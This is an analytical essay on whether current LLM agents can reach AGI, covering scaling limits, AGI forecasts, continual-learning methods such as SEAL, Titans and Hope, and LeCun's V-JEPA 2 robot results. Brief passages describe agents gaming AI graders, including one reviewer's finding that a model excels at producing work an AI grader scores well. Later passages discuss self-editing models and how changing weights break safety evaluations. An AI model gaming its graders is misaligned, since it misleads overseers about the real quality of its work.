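People who have built these systems disagree about how much is missing. According to Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, thinks that AGI needs transformers, large-scale training on text, and reasoning, and that all three already exist. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* reports that Jerry Tworek, who worked on o1, once thought scaling reinforcement learning would lead straight to AGI. He now thinks AGI also requires continual learning and perception through several senses, but he still expects it by 2029.

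John Schulman, who led the work on human feedback behind ChatGPT, has a good explanation of why such lists grow. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a conversation with Patel (2026), he describes a cycle in which a new model amazes people, they call it AGI, and after about a month of use it starts to seem dumb. Each model catches up with people in some areas, and then the areas where it is still weak, or can't check its own work well enough, become the bottleneck. He finds it hard to predict how many more times this will happen. In the same discussion, Beren Millidge, whose company Zyphra develops open models, says he already sees reinforcement learning generalise. He therefore thinks it unlikely that AI will excel at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment but still fall short in the real world.

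*ChatGPT co-inventor says chat models were never going to get us to*, an unsigned daily.dev article, attributes a stronger view to Schulman, that skill at conversation was never a route to general intelligence, but doesn't quote him. Even if the summary is accurate, his point would be about models trained to chat, whereas present agents get much of their ability from training on tasks.

Judgment is the hardest case for the premise that the remaining gaps resemble those already closed. A program can't check the choice of a research direction the way it checks mathematics and code, at least not soon enough to train on the result. Developers can have another model grade the work, but then the agent may just learn to produce what the grader rates highly. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi's review of GPT-6.2 Astra, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems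 but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He finds it very good at producing work that an AI grader would score well. One reviewer's impression doesn't show that the gap is permanent, and Sam Altman has acknowledged that the models need work to become "nice to work with". But if training on checkable tasks doesn't improve judgment, closing this gap will take more than the methods that closed earlier ones.

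### A proof that agents are the path?

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) make a theoretical argument for agentic AI in *Position*, a position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They call agentic AI "a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI" and define it as a group of specialised agents, each with its own parameters, and a router that sends every task to the right agent. They compare this with a single, "monolithic" model.

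Their first step is what they call the Average Trap. Suppose there are K tasks, that task k makes up a share αₖ of the work, and that the weights θₖ would be best for it. One model has to use the same weights θ for everything, and its loss exceeds that of the specialists by roughly

Σₖ (αₖ/2) · (θ − θₖ)ᵀ Hₖ (θ − θₖ),

where Hₖ measures how steeply the loss on task k rises around its best point. Unless all the tasks have the same best weights, this penalty is greater than zero.

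The second step compares how much the two systems learn from N examples. The full input has D dimensions, meaning that D numbers describe it, but the inputs for any one task vary in at most d of these ways, and d is much smaller. According to the paper the errors shrink roughly as

single model: N^(−1/D),  specialists: K · N^(−1/d).

With D = 20, d = 4, ten tasks, 100 million examples and the constants set to 1, the single model's error is 0.40 and the specialists' is 0.10, and more data widens the gap.

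The two steps make incompatible assumptions. The Average Trap assumes that each task has a single best setting of the weights nearby and that these settings conflict. The second step assumes a model large enough to fit all its training data. Such a model can fit every task at once, so there is no conflict and no penalty. A large network can use one part for law and another for chess, as long as the input shows which task it is.

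The specialists in the error comparison also have information that the single model lacks. Liao and colleagues assume that the router is nearly perfect and that each agent already knows which few dimensions matter for its task. In their analysis, the single model has to cover all D dimensions "in the absence of structural assumptions", although by their own definition the data has the structure that helps the specialists. If the examples lay along a few roads on a map, a learner that copies the nearest known example would need enough examples to cover the roads, but none for the land between them. One learner can do this for all the roads, and its error then depends on d in the same way as the specialists' error does.

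They also consider the cost of routing and conclude that there is a best number of agents. Their formula includes the term KC/N^(1/d), where K is the number of agents and C is a constant, and this term is supposed to fall as agents are added. As written, it rises with K, and so does the cost of routing, so the best number of agents is one. Dividing the work more finely might lower d enough to support their conclusion, but the formula doesn't include that effect.

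Even if the proof were sound, it would have little to do with Codex or Claude Code, which the paper cites as early examples of agentic AI. When a coding agent hands part of a job to a helper, the helper is often the same model with a different prompt. The helper then has the same weights, so it gains nothing from the specialisation in the proof. Liao and colleagues also accept that a mixture-of-experts network already does a form of routing, so their monolithic model poorly describes many current LLMs. The derivation also starts from a fixed list of K tasks, while AGI has to handle tasks that nobody has listed.

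The paper reports no experiments. Its derivation supports only a weaker claim than its title makes, that well-chosen specialists can beat a generalist that is too small for all their tasks. In the abstract they gave the conference, Liao and colleagues call the generalisation "superior", while the paper calls it "exponentially superior". *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) is closer to how companies build agents. It treats improvements to memory, context, tools and verification as a second kind of scaling, alongside scaling the model. But its thesis is about how to study and evaluate agents, and it doesn't try to prove that they lead to AGI.

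### Whether compute, data and money will last

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Part of his case is in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), which analyses charts OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics test, an improvement that took 100 times more thinking per problem would have taken about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If that holds generally, companies have to improve models through either enormous training runs or longer thinking, which they pay for every time someone uses the model.

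A related argument is that the recent speed-up came from an increase in reinforcement learning's share of training compute, which cannot be repeated. Suppose that share is 1%, and total compute quadruples every year. A company that raises the share to half within a year multiplies its reinforcement learning compute by 200. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as the total, which is fourfold a year. *METR Time Horizons* therefore forecasts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but it still gives a median of three years to AGI.

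Epoch is more optimistic about the inputs. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined electric power, chip production, data and the delays inside very large clusters of chips. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, some 10,000 times more than GPT-4 took, would probably be feasible by 2030 if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. This addresses the worry that scaling will hit a physical limit in the next few years, but not Ord's doubt about how much each further multiple of compute will help. On that question, more direct evidence comes from Epoch's index, whose frontier rose about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026 with no visible slowdown, though these data can't rule out one that begins in 2027. Astra's results without written reasoning also suggest that longer thinking is not the only source of recent gains.

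It is less certain that there will be enough data. Epoch estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and that developers would use them up between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning lets a model generate its own training data, but mainly where a program can check the answers. A shortage of text would therefore be most serious in fields where programs can't check the answers, which are also the fields where agents are already weakest.

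Companies could also choose to slow progress. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published an essay favouring limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each new threshold, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). The company added that its pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Such a slowdown, like a loss of funding, would not be evidence that LLM agents are unable to reach AGI.

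Even in Aschenbrenner's version of the argument, the best known among optimists, the premise about resources holds for only a few more years. He argues that companies are using up gains they can't repeat, since spending on training can't keep growing many times faster than the economy. If AGI has not arrived by about 2030, he thinks it could take much longer.

### What the forecasts assume about the system

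Published forecasts of AGI are spread over more than twenty years, partly because they are forecasts of different things.

| Forecast | Date | What has to exist | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, original *AI 2027* scenario (April 2025) | March 2027 | AI that does the work of the best programmers at an AI company, faster and more cheaply | LLM agents, in effect |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" (July 2026) | August 2028 | A system that passes four tests, including a Turing test and an old video game | One unified system of any design |
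| Metaculus, "first general AI system" (July 2026) | October 2032 | A system that passes harder tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car | One unified system of any design |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (spring 2026) | 2047 | AI on sale that beats strong professionals in every desk occupation | Any |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (spring 2026) | 2050 | The same | Any |

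The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group, and its scenario described one plausible course of events. The group has since revised its dates. Its April 2026 update uses a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months for METR's time horizons, so its method still assumes that progress continues along the curve for LLM agents. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are medians that assume AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical expert considers 80% likely. The institute has observed that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

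Metaculus comes closest to a condition on the design. Its rules exclude a collection of separate programs, each built for one of the tests, and require a system integrated enough to explain, for example, how it reached an answer. An LLM agent could meet that condition, and so could something entirely different. Anyone who wants to use these dates in the dispute over current agents needs a second number:

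P(LLM agents reach AGI first, by year T) = P(AGI by T) × P(it is an LLM agent, given AGI by T).

As a hypothetical example, if someone thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2032, and an 80% chance that AGI arriving by then would be an LLM agent, they should put a 40% chance on current agents getting there first by that year. None of the forecasts in the table gives the second probability. It should be higher for earlier dates, because a new kind of system would take time to invent, scale up and improve beyond LLM agents, which are also improving.

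## Whether agents can keep learning after training

Current agents stop learning when developers release them, which is one reason to expect a new kind of system to reach AGI first. Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skills during use without losing old ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that insiders disagree about how hard it will be to achieve. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within a few years, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem is easier than it looks. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

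Suppose the agent working on the README finds out, after an hour of failed attempts, that diagrams in this project display properly in only one file format. Its weights don't change, so it will have this information the next morning only if the conversation is still open or the harness saved a note. A note is enough for a fact like this, but it may not be enough for a skill. Someone who has drawn a project's diagrams for a year has become faster and better at it, but couldn't write down most of what has changed.

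*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, calls it a paradox that LLMs have two extraordinary memories, their weights and their context window, yet nothing passes from the context window into the weights. The weights hold more facts than a person could learn in several lifetimes, and a context window of 128,000 tokens holds a 300-page book word for word.

### Why developers can't just keep training

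The obvious remedy is to go on training the model on whatever it meets at work. Suppose that earlier training has brought the weights θ close to a low point of the loss on the old tasks, L₀, and that training on a new task then moves them by δ. The slope at a low point is about zero, so the old loss changes by roughly

L₀(θ + δ) − L₀(θ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ,

where H measures how sharply the old loss curves upward in each direction. Moving a weight by 0.2 adds 2 to the old loss if the curvature there is 100, but only 0.02 if the curvature is 1. Training on the new task alone can't favour the harmless change, because the new loss contains no information about the old tasks. The model gets better at the new task and may become much worse at the old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

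Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, penalising changes to weights that the old tasks depend on, or putting the new knowledge into added weights. But a model that resists change also learns less. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* traces this dilemma between stability and plasticity to Stephen Grossberg's work in the 1980s.

It is unclear how serious forgetting still is for large models. Luo (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, reports that a new training method cut forgetting by 13.7% in an open model with 8 billion weights. If that is a relative reduction, most of the forgetting remained. But Hu, Shim and colleagues, in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained robot-control models on one task after another with no special protection against forgetting, and this often did better than sophisticated methods. They attribute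 the stability to the combination of a large pretrained model, reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, and training only a small set of added weights. Some of the forgetting measured in tests may also be a change of habit, such as a new answer format, in a model that still has the knowledge.

### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Another hope is that a model could pick up the ability to learn by imitating learners. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued in March 2026 that this will not work. His argument has three premises:

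1. A person improves over months because a learning algorithm runs in the brain and makes lasting changes there.
2. A network with fixed weights that imitated this person over the same months would have to simulate that algorithm, with everything it had changed so far, in its context and internal activity.
3. No practical network can do this for a long stretch of learning.

He concludes that a network can't acquire continual learning by imitation.

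To support the first premise, Byrnes distinguishes keeping track of information from building new ways to think, as AlphaZero did when it went from random weights to expert play. He writes that no system of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old specialist without the twenty years in between, and that no context window can turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

Byrnes's main example for the second premise is a deep Q network, a program from 2013 that learned Atari games by trial and error. He imagines training a transformer to predict the program's moves over a million steps, as the program goes from random to skilled play, and then freezing the transformer. He doesn't expect the frozen transformer to keep improving over the next ten million moves and surpass the play it was trained on. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would discover the learning algorithm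 and run it, but training a transformer only finds the transformer whose output comes closest to the deep Q network's moves.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Byrnes accepts that a transformer can imitate a few steps of learning in its context, as Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022. A commenter adds that a network with D layers can carry out at most about D such steps in one pass. In a footnote, Byrnes says that 10,000 passes with written reasoning would change nothing. This claim is too strong in theory, because Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, and hence any learning algorithm, if it writes enough steps. Byrnes grants this possibility elsewhere but considers it unrealistic.

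A rough calculation supports him on literal simulation. The 2013 program had about 700,000 weights. At two tokens each, writing them out would take more than a million tokens, and the transformer would have to rewrite the list after every update, perhaps a million times. But the calculation doesn't rule out learning with less computation, since a model may not need to simulate a particular algorithm to keep improving at a task.

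Byrnes warns readers not to conclude that LLMs are dumb or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He leaves open whether imitation mainly drives current models after their other training. His argument also doesn't rule out a program that repeatedly retrains an LLM on its own experience. The learning would then come from the program that updates the weights, so it would count as real continual learning by his standards, even if it worked poorly.

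### Which LLMs he meant

One commenter asked Byrnes whether "LLMs" meant only base models, which are trained just to predict text, or also models that have gone through reinforcement learning. If he meant both, the commenter said, it was odd to discuss them as though they had learned only by imitation. Byrnes replied that he had been "a bit sloppy" and had mixed several claims. He does think that most of what LLMs can do comes from imitation, but he had not argued for that. He also thinks that no training, including reinforcement learning, can teach a network with fixed weights to learn continually, and he says his reasoning supports this stronger claim.

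The stronger claim needs more support than the original one. An imitator has a definite target, so the second premise can specify what the imitator would have to simulate. Reinforcement learning rewards any method that raises the score, so a model that has to work for days to earn its reward could develop a habit of keeping excellent notes without simulating anything like a brain. Whether Byrnes is right about post-trained models depends on how much such habits can achieve.

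Byrnes and another commenter argued about this through a thought experiment in which developers remove linear algebra, and everything that builds on it, from an LLM's training data. The developers then put several textbooks on the subject into the LLM's context and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes strongly predicts that it would fail. He argues that a reader must already understand matrices to follow a sentence about eigenvectors, and that a network with fixed weights has only a fixed number of layers to get from matrices to eigenvectors. He says the LLM's own notes wouldn't help, because it would understand them no better than the textbooks.

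The commenter answers that written tokens carry results from the last layers back to the first. A good explanation of matrices in the notes could leave less for each later pass to work out, and reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit it. Notes work this way in the cup game, where each line makes the next one easy. Byrnes in effect claims that new concepts can't be divided into steps that small. The commenter concedes that current models are bad at this, but adds that automating AI research may not require learning anything as deep as linear algebra. Nobody has run the experiment, which would require training an LLM from scratch on filtered text.

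Ordinary benchmarks can't easily show whether agents can keep learning after training. Someone pointed out that agents now do software jobs that take people eight hours, and that such jobs involve some learning. Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do them without learning anything new.

Researchers have also tried to train networks on records of other programs learning, and some claim that the networks learned how to learn. Byrnes thinks these papers are misleading. In his analogy, a player who watches a friend find a monster's weak point can then beat the monster quickly without having become any better at learning. Byrnes proposes ending the training records while the original program is still improving, then checking whether the network overtakes it. One commenter who had cited such a paper as a counterexample later agreed that he had misread its graph.

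Another commenter produced a very small success. He had a network imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, which at step t picks the machine i with the highest value of

x̄ᵢ + √(2 ln t / nᵢ),

where x̄ᵢ is the average payout so far and nᵢ is the number of tries. He trained the network on runs of 50 steps, and he reports that it continued to learn correctly up to step 100. The method has to remember only two numbers per machine, so this is very far from simulating a brain. It does suggest that Byrnes's conclusion depends on how much the learner has to store and update, and is not true of all learning.

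### The case that notes are enough

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay from early 2026, accepts that updating a model's weights during use may stay difficult, but argues that this hardly matters. After each job, the agent writes a few short memories that always stay in its context, such as the language a company prefers, and detailed documentation that it can look up when needed.

The essay illustrates the capacity with made-up numbers. With a window of 1,000,000 tokens, a job that needs 500,000 of them, and ten jobs a day that each leave 1,000 tokens of memories, the space lasts

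(1,000,000 − 500,000) / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

The essay suggests that people need long-term memory because they can hold only about ten things in mind at once, so a system that can hold a million tokens might do without it. If an agent added only 1,000 tokens of notes a day, it could go on for over a year before filling that space. By then the developer may have released a better model, which could inherit the notes and compress them.

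This arithmetic is about storing information. In the discussion below the essay, a critic objects that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context, but not how to play like the best humans. The essay's author replies that Claude can play a newly invented game after reading the rules, and would improve if it wrote down the reasons for its mistakes. They disagree about how much a model could learn this way, and neither offers a measurement. The author concedes that real gains in intelligence would have to wait for the next model.

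Another commenter who replied to Byrnes had long argued that learning in context would never be enough, but found that this view had made his predictions worse. He now weakly prefers to bet that small changes will be enough, such as occasional fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or training a model on its own reasoning. Both change the weights, so he could be right even if Byrnes's whole argument is correct. Their dispute here is about whether regularly updating an agent's weights can work and whether it counts as a small modification.

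### Patel's case from slow economic use

Patel thinks agents' inability to keep learning after training explains why they have had limited economic value outside programming. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table said that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel argues that every job contains hundreds of such tasks, which differ between laboratories and even from day to day, so building a training process for each isn't worthwhile. People are valuable, in his view, because they learn these tasks from experience and a little feedback.

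He rejects the usual explanation, that businesses are slow to adopt new technology. He argues that an AI that could do a colleague's work would be easier to take on than a person, since it could read all of a company's messages in minutes and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself. He also points out that developers pay for training environments that teach models to use a browser or build a spreadsheet. He argues that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent.

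That dilemma is less strict than it looks, because a company may want to sell a useful spreadsheet agent this year even if it expects a better learner in three years. Teaching a common skill once is also more efficient than having every copy of an agent learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but not for skills specific to one workplace.

One comment on his essay proposes that a large group of agents could learn skills that a single agent can't, by noticing which skills they lack, building training environments for them and updating the shared model. The model might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but with tens of thousands of copies at work it could still learn many jobs faster than people do. The commenter notes that this wouldn't work for a skill such as winning a war, because nobody can practise it in a thousand separate wars.

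Slow economic use is evidence that agents lack something, but gaps other than an inability to keep learning could also explain it. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agent fails one in five 15-minute jobs, which would make it hard to employ even with a perfect memory. Patel's examples also involve both remembering what was learned and learning from few examples. A system could remember everything it learned and still need thousands of examples where a person needs five. The macrophage task seems to require learning from few examples at least as much as remembering them.

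Patel expects continual learning to develop gradually rather than through one breakthrough, like in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers are still improving. He expected a first version within a year and thought that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He also expects to find by 2030 that AGI needs something besides continual learning.

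### Methods that leave the weights alone during use

Most current work leaves the model's weights unchanged. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that researchers largely treat continual learning as a problem of managing context.

The simplest method is to keep more of the agent's history in the prompt. This works well when the material fits, as Lencevicius found with GPT-6 Luna. Finding and combining facts in very long texts is harder. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that GPT-4 failed at about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens on BABILong, a test that scatters the facts needed to answer a question through a long document. Later models handle long texts better.

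A second method is for the agent to write notes and retrieve them later. ReasoningBank, which stores lessons from earlier attempts, raised an agent's score by 8.3 points on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. This figure is second-hand, from an anonymous explainer, *Continuous learning for agents is splitting into two worlds* (2026). In another design, software stores a long text as a variable in a Python program, and the model writes code to search it and calls copies of itself on the pieces. With GPT-5, this design did better than reading the text directly, even when the text fitted into the model's context window. The median cost was similar, but the runs took several times as long.

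Better scores with notes don't always mean that the agent learned something. Continual Learning Bench, a benchmark from 2026, has agents work through each sequence of tasks twice, once with what they kept from earlier tasks and once without. The difference,

gain = score with history − score without history,

separates learning from what the model could already do. Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley who helped to create it, told a conference that people talk about how smart agents are and not about how much they learn. The systems tested ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Simply keeping the history in the context beat dedicated memory products, according to An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026). That is bad news for the products, but it also means that much of the benefit came from the least elaborate method.

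The third method trains the model to manage its notes. *When Memories Get Good* sketches how. After a task the model writes memories, fresh copies use them on later tasks, and the reward is

R = Σᵢ sᵢ − λm,

where sᵢ is the score on later task i, m is the length of the memories and λ sets the penalty for length. About 89% of the later tasks would be similar to the first one and 10% would be unrelated, so that the model also learned when to ignore its notes. (The essay complains that Kimi K2.5, an open model, brings up irrelevant notes at every opportunity.) Its author has not tested the scheme.

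In *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 218 papers on agent memory from 2023 to 2025 and report that developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train what an agent keeps in its context. One method, Context-Folding, trains an agent to open a separate branch for each subtask and then replace the branch with a short summary, which reduced the active context it needed to a tenth. But Context-Folding manages memory within a long task, and it is not evidence that an agent can build up a skill over months.

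### Methods that change the weights

Periodic fine-tuning is the smallest step beyond notes. Developers often use LoRA, which keeps a large grid of weights W unchanged and trains two narrow grids, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. In February 2026 the company Sakana AI published a network that reads a document and immediately produces such an addition, without fine-tuning.

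Researchers at Georgia Tech tested whether fine-tuning can teach a model about new events. They invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, so no model could have read about them. Their method, Synapse, uses a second model to write news articles, questions, and right and wrong answers about the events, then trains the first model on this material. Inc. Russia reported that Llama 3.1 answered 73.67% of the questions correctly with Synapse, against 63.32% with one of the best alternatives, and Gemma 3 scored 79.07% against 53.73%. The advantage was largest on questions that connected several events. The updated models were sometimes worse at exact numbers, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and looking up the answer still worked better for those. This suggests storing facts in notes and the connections between them in the weights.

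Companies already sell periodic retraining. Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, connects open models to a customer's work applications, collects feedback and retrains the models automatically, according to Inc. Russia. Its customers include Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers. The coding assistant Cursor can turn users' sessions into training data in 1.5 to 2 hours, according to the anonymous explainer. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that adding agents' successful sessions to a monthly training run is not continual learning. That is true of the agent at work, whose weights are fixed for the month, but less clearly true of the wider system that includes the training process. Businesses may also refuse to let a developer train on their private data, and then lessons from that data can't reach the shared model.

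More ambitious systems fold the weight changes into the agent's own operation. These are the main published results.

| System | Reported result | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL (June 2025) | 47.0% on questions about a passage no longer in view, against 33.5% after training on the passage itself | 7 billion weights |
| Titans (December 2024) | Over 90% on BABILong at 1 million tokens | 760 million |
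| Hope (November 2025) | Over 90% on BABILong at 10 million tokens | 1.3 billion from scratch, 8 billion converted |
| Google's sleep method (October 2026) | Almost no loss of earlier languages after learning new ones | 8 billion |
| Self-editing model (November 2026) | 63.8% on 490 mathematics problems, up from 57.2% | 27 billion |

SEAL, a method from researchers at MIT, has a model read a passage, write its own training material about it, and train on that material. Reinforcement learning rewards material that improves the model's later answers. When the model learned many passages in a row, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

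Titans, from Google, adds a small memory network to a transformer. Each new token supplies a key k and a value v, and the memory's weights W change so that the key will bring back the value:

Uₜ = ηₜUₜ₋₁ − λₜ∇‖f(kₜ; Wₜ₋₁) − vₜ‖²,  Wₜ = (1 − αₜ)Wₜ₋₁ + Uₜ.

Here f is the memory's output, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction of change in W that would most increase the memory's error, so the memory changes W in the opposite direction. Surprising tokens cause large errors and therefore large changes. The factor η carries some of the last change forward, λ sets how fast the memory learns, and α lets old content fade. The model learns how to set all three during ordinary training before release.

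Hope extends this idea with a chain of blocks that update at different rates, so that fast blocks take in new material and slow ones retain lasting knowledge. In one experiment, models learned to translate two languages with few speakers, Manchu and then Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning, they lost much of their ability in the first language when they learned the second. A Llama model converted to use three update rates almost recovered the score it had when it learned one language alone.

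Google's latest version adds a schedule of "awake" and "sleep" periods, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. While awake, the model holds new information in its fast blocks. During sleep, it takes no input and moves that information into previously unused groups of weights, which protects the weights already in use. It then generates practice examples that mix different fields, selects the useful ones and trains on them. Search Engine Journal points out that people still set the training rules and that the network's design stays the same.

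Jiajun Fan and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other American universities gave the self-editing model access to its own weights, a set of graded answers to practice problems, and a Python workspace with no training tools. The model could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. Three of the eight sessions in the main set led to a submitted edit, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains never accumulated as they would need to in continual learning.

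Two weeks earlier, researchers at MIT had reported that GPT-6 Astra raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* explains that Astra was repairing a known fault in a model thousands of times smaller than itself. The small model therefore probably had most of the recovered ability already.

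All of these systems are much smaller than the models in commercial agents. Several of the tests measure long-text recall, which is closer to keeping information than to gaining a skill. The results are promising on forgetting but provide little evidence about whether an agent could become an expert in a new field. Supporting Douglas's prediction for 2026 would take much stronger evidence.

Separate weights for each user would also cost more to run. A provider now serves many users at once with one set of weights, which its chips read once for the whole batch. One participant in the *Prosaic Continual Learning* discussion estimated that, at $10 per million tokens, a provider could afford to read about 85 GB of private weights for every token. That is enough for a large personal network, so cost alone may not rule out separate weights. He added that no current method would train deep new skills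 into those weights.

### Is an agent that updates its own weights a new kind of system?

An agent that keeps learning after training usually still counts as a current system if judged by a list of its parts. SEAL, a fine-tuned agent and most versions of Titans keep self-attention, so they satisfy Matthew Barnett's list. The version of Hope without attention probably doesn't. The list is also a poor guide to what "updating weights" means. Brumby and Titans both rewrite stored numbers at every token, but people call Brumby's grid of numbers a state and the numbers in Titans' small network weights. The difference is partly one of naming. It matters more whether the changes last after the job and how much they can hold.

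Judging by common ancestry leads to a similar answer. An agent that fine-tunes itself is a direct descendant of its earlier version. Titans and Hope, like the hybrids, have two lines of descent. A system that learned everything by trial and error from the start would be much more distantly related to current agents.

Researchers could work out how much extra training before release would match an agent's improvement from a month on the job, a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. None of the published results includes that comparison, so we can't yet draw conclusions from the size of the improvement.

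Developers test a model before releasing it, but if its weights change with every conversation, the test results soon stop applying to it. A measured time horizon, for example, would describe only one copy of the model on the day it was tested. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* adds that people can delete a harmful document from an agent's notes, but don't know how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its weights.

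Periodic retraining just means more frequent releases, so it avoids most of this if the developer tests each version before release. *When Memories Get Good* describes a scenario in which the 50 days between models shrink to a day or an hour, until the process is the same as continual learning. At some point there is no time to test between updates. A safety evaluation that takes a week allows weekly updates but not hourly ones. By the carry-over criterion, a system updated too often to test each version is a new kind of system. Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every model that edits itself. Such agents would still count as the current kind of system, but they could learn only as fast as people can check them.

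## World models, learning from experience and symbolic reasoning as missing parts

Even an agent that learned safely from every job might still lack something AGI requires. Yann LeCun thinks current agents have no proper model of the physical world. Reinforcement learning researchers Richard Sutton and David Silver think agents should learn mainly from their own experience rather than from human data. Gary Marcus thinks they need explicit symbols and rules. Researchers have built at least a partial version of each proposal, so we can examine results as well as arguments.

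### LeCun's case against predicting words

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded a start-up, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence). He was still calling LLMs a dead end in July 2026, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that he accepts LLMs are useful and will get better at writing code, but doesn't think this will lead to human-level intelligence.

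One of his arguments compares an LLM with a small child. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two million bytes a second, the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

A very large LLM trains on some 30 trillion tokens, or about 10¹⁴ bytes. A child learns how cups fall and doors open from roughly the same amount of visual data, most of which is not in any text. The comparison is crude, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next and so adds little information. Current models also train on images, and some on video.

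LeCun also argues that developers can't train models on video the way they train them on text. A language model assigns probabilities to roughly a hundred thousand possible tokens, but no model can do the same for every possible next frame of a video. Much of each frame is also unpredictable, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, and a model that has to predict pixels uses capacity on such details. LeCun therefore blames the training objective of predicting raw data.

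### How JEPA works

LeCun proposed an alternative in 2022 called JEPA, the joint embedding predictive architecture. It predicts an abstract description of the missing data instead of the data. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a paper on which LeCun is an author, trained a version on more than a million hours of internet video. Each training step works like this:

1. Software cuts a clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and removes some of them.
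2. A network called the encoder turns each remaining block into a list of numbers, its representation.
3. Another network, the predictor, takes these lists and the positions of the missing blocks, and outputs a guess at the representation of each missing block.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the complete clip. Its representations of the missing blocks serve as the right answers.

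Training makes this error as small as possible:

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁.

Here x is the clip with gaps, y is the complete clip, E is the encoder, Ē is its slow copy, P is the predictor and Δ marks the positions of the gaps. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. The formula does not compare pixels, so the encoder can keep the path of a thrown ball and discard the leaves in the background.

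The encoder could meet this objective without learning anything by giving every block the same representation, since every guess would then be right. The slow copy is there to prevent this. Its weights are a running average of the encoder's recent weights, and training doesn't adjust them directly.

A model trained this way can fill in gaps in a video, but it can't predict the effect of a particular action. To add this ability, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The predictor takes the representation of the current frame, the arm's position and an action (seven numbers for the change in position, angle and grip), and predicts the representation of the next frame.

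To use the model, someone gives the robot a photograph of the goal. Software then looks for the actions a that minimise

‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁,

where s is the arm's position, z represents the current camera view and z_goal represents the photograph. In one comparison the software tried 800 random actions, kept the best, sampled again near those, and repeated this for ten rounds. The robot carried out the result, took a new picture and started the search again.

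### What V-JEPA 2 did with robots

The tests took place in two laboratories that do not appear in the training video. The other model, Octo, is earlier and learned to imitate recorded demonstrations. Each figure is an average over ten attempts in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
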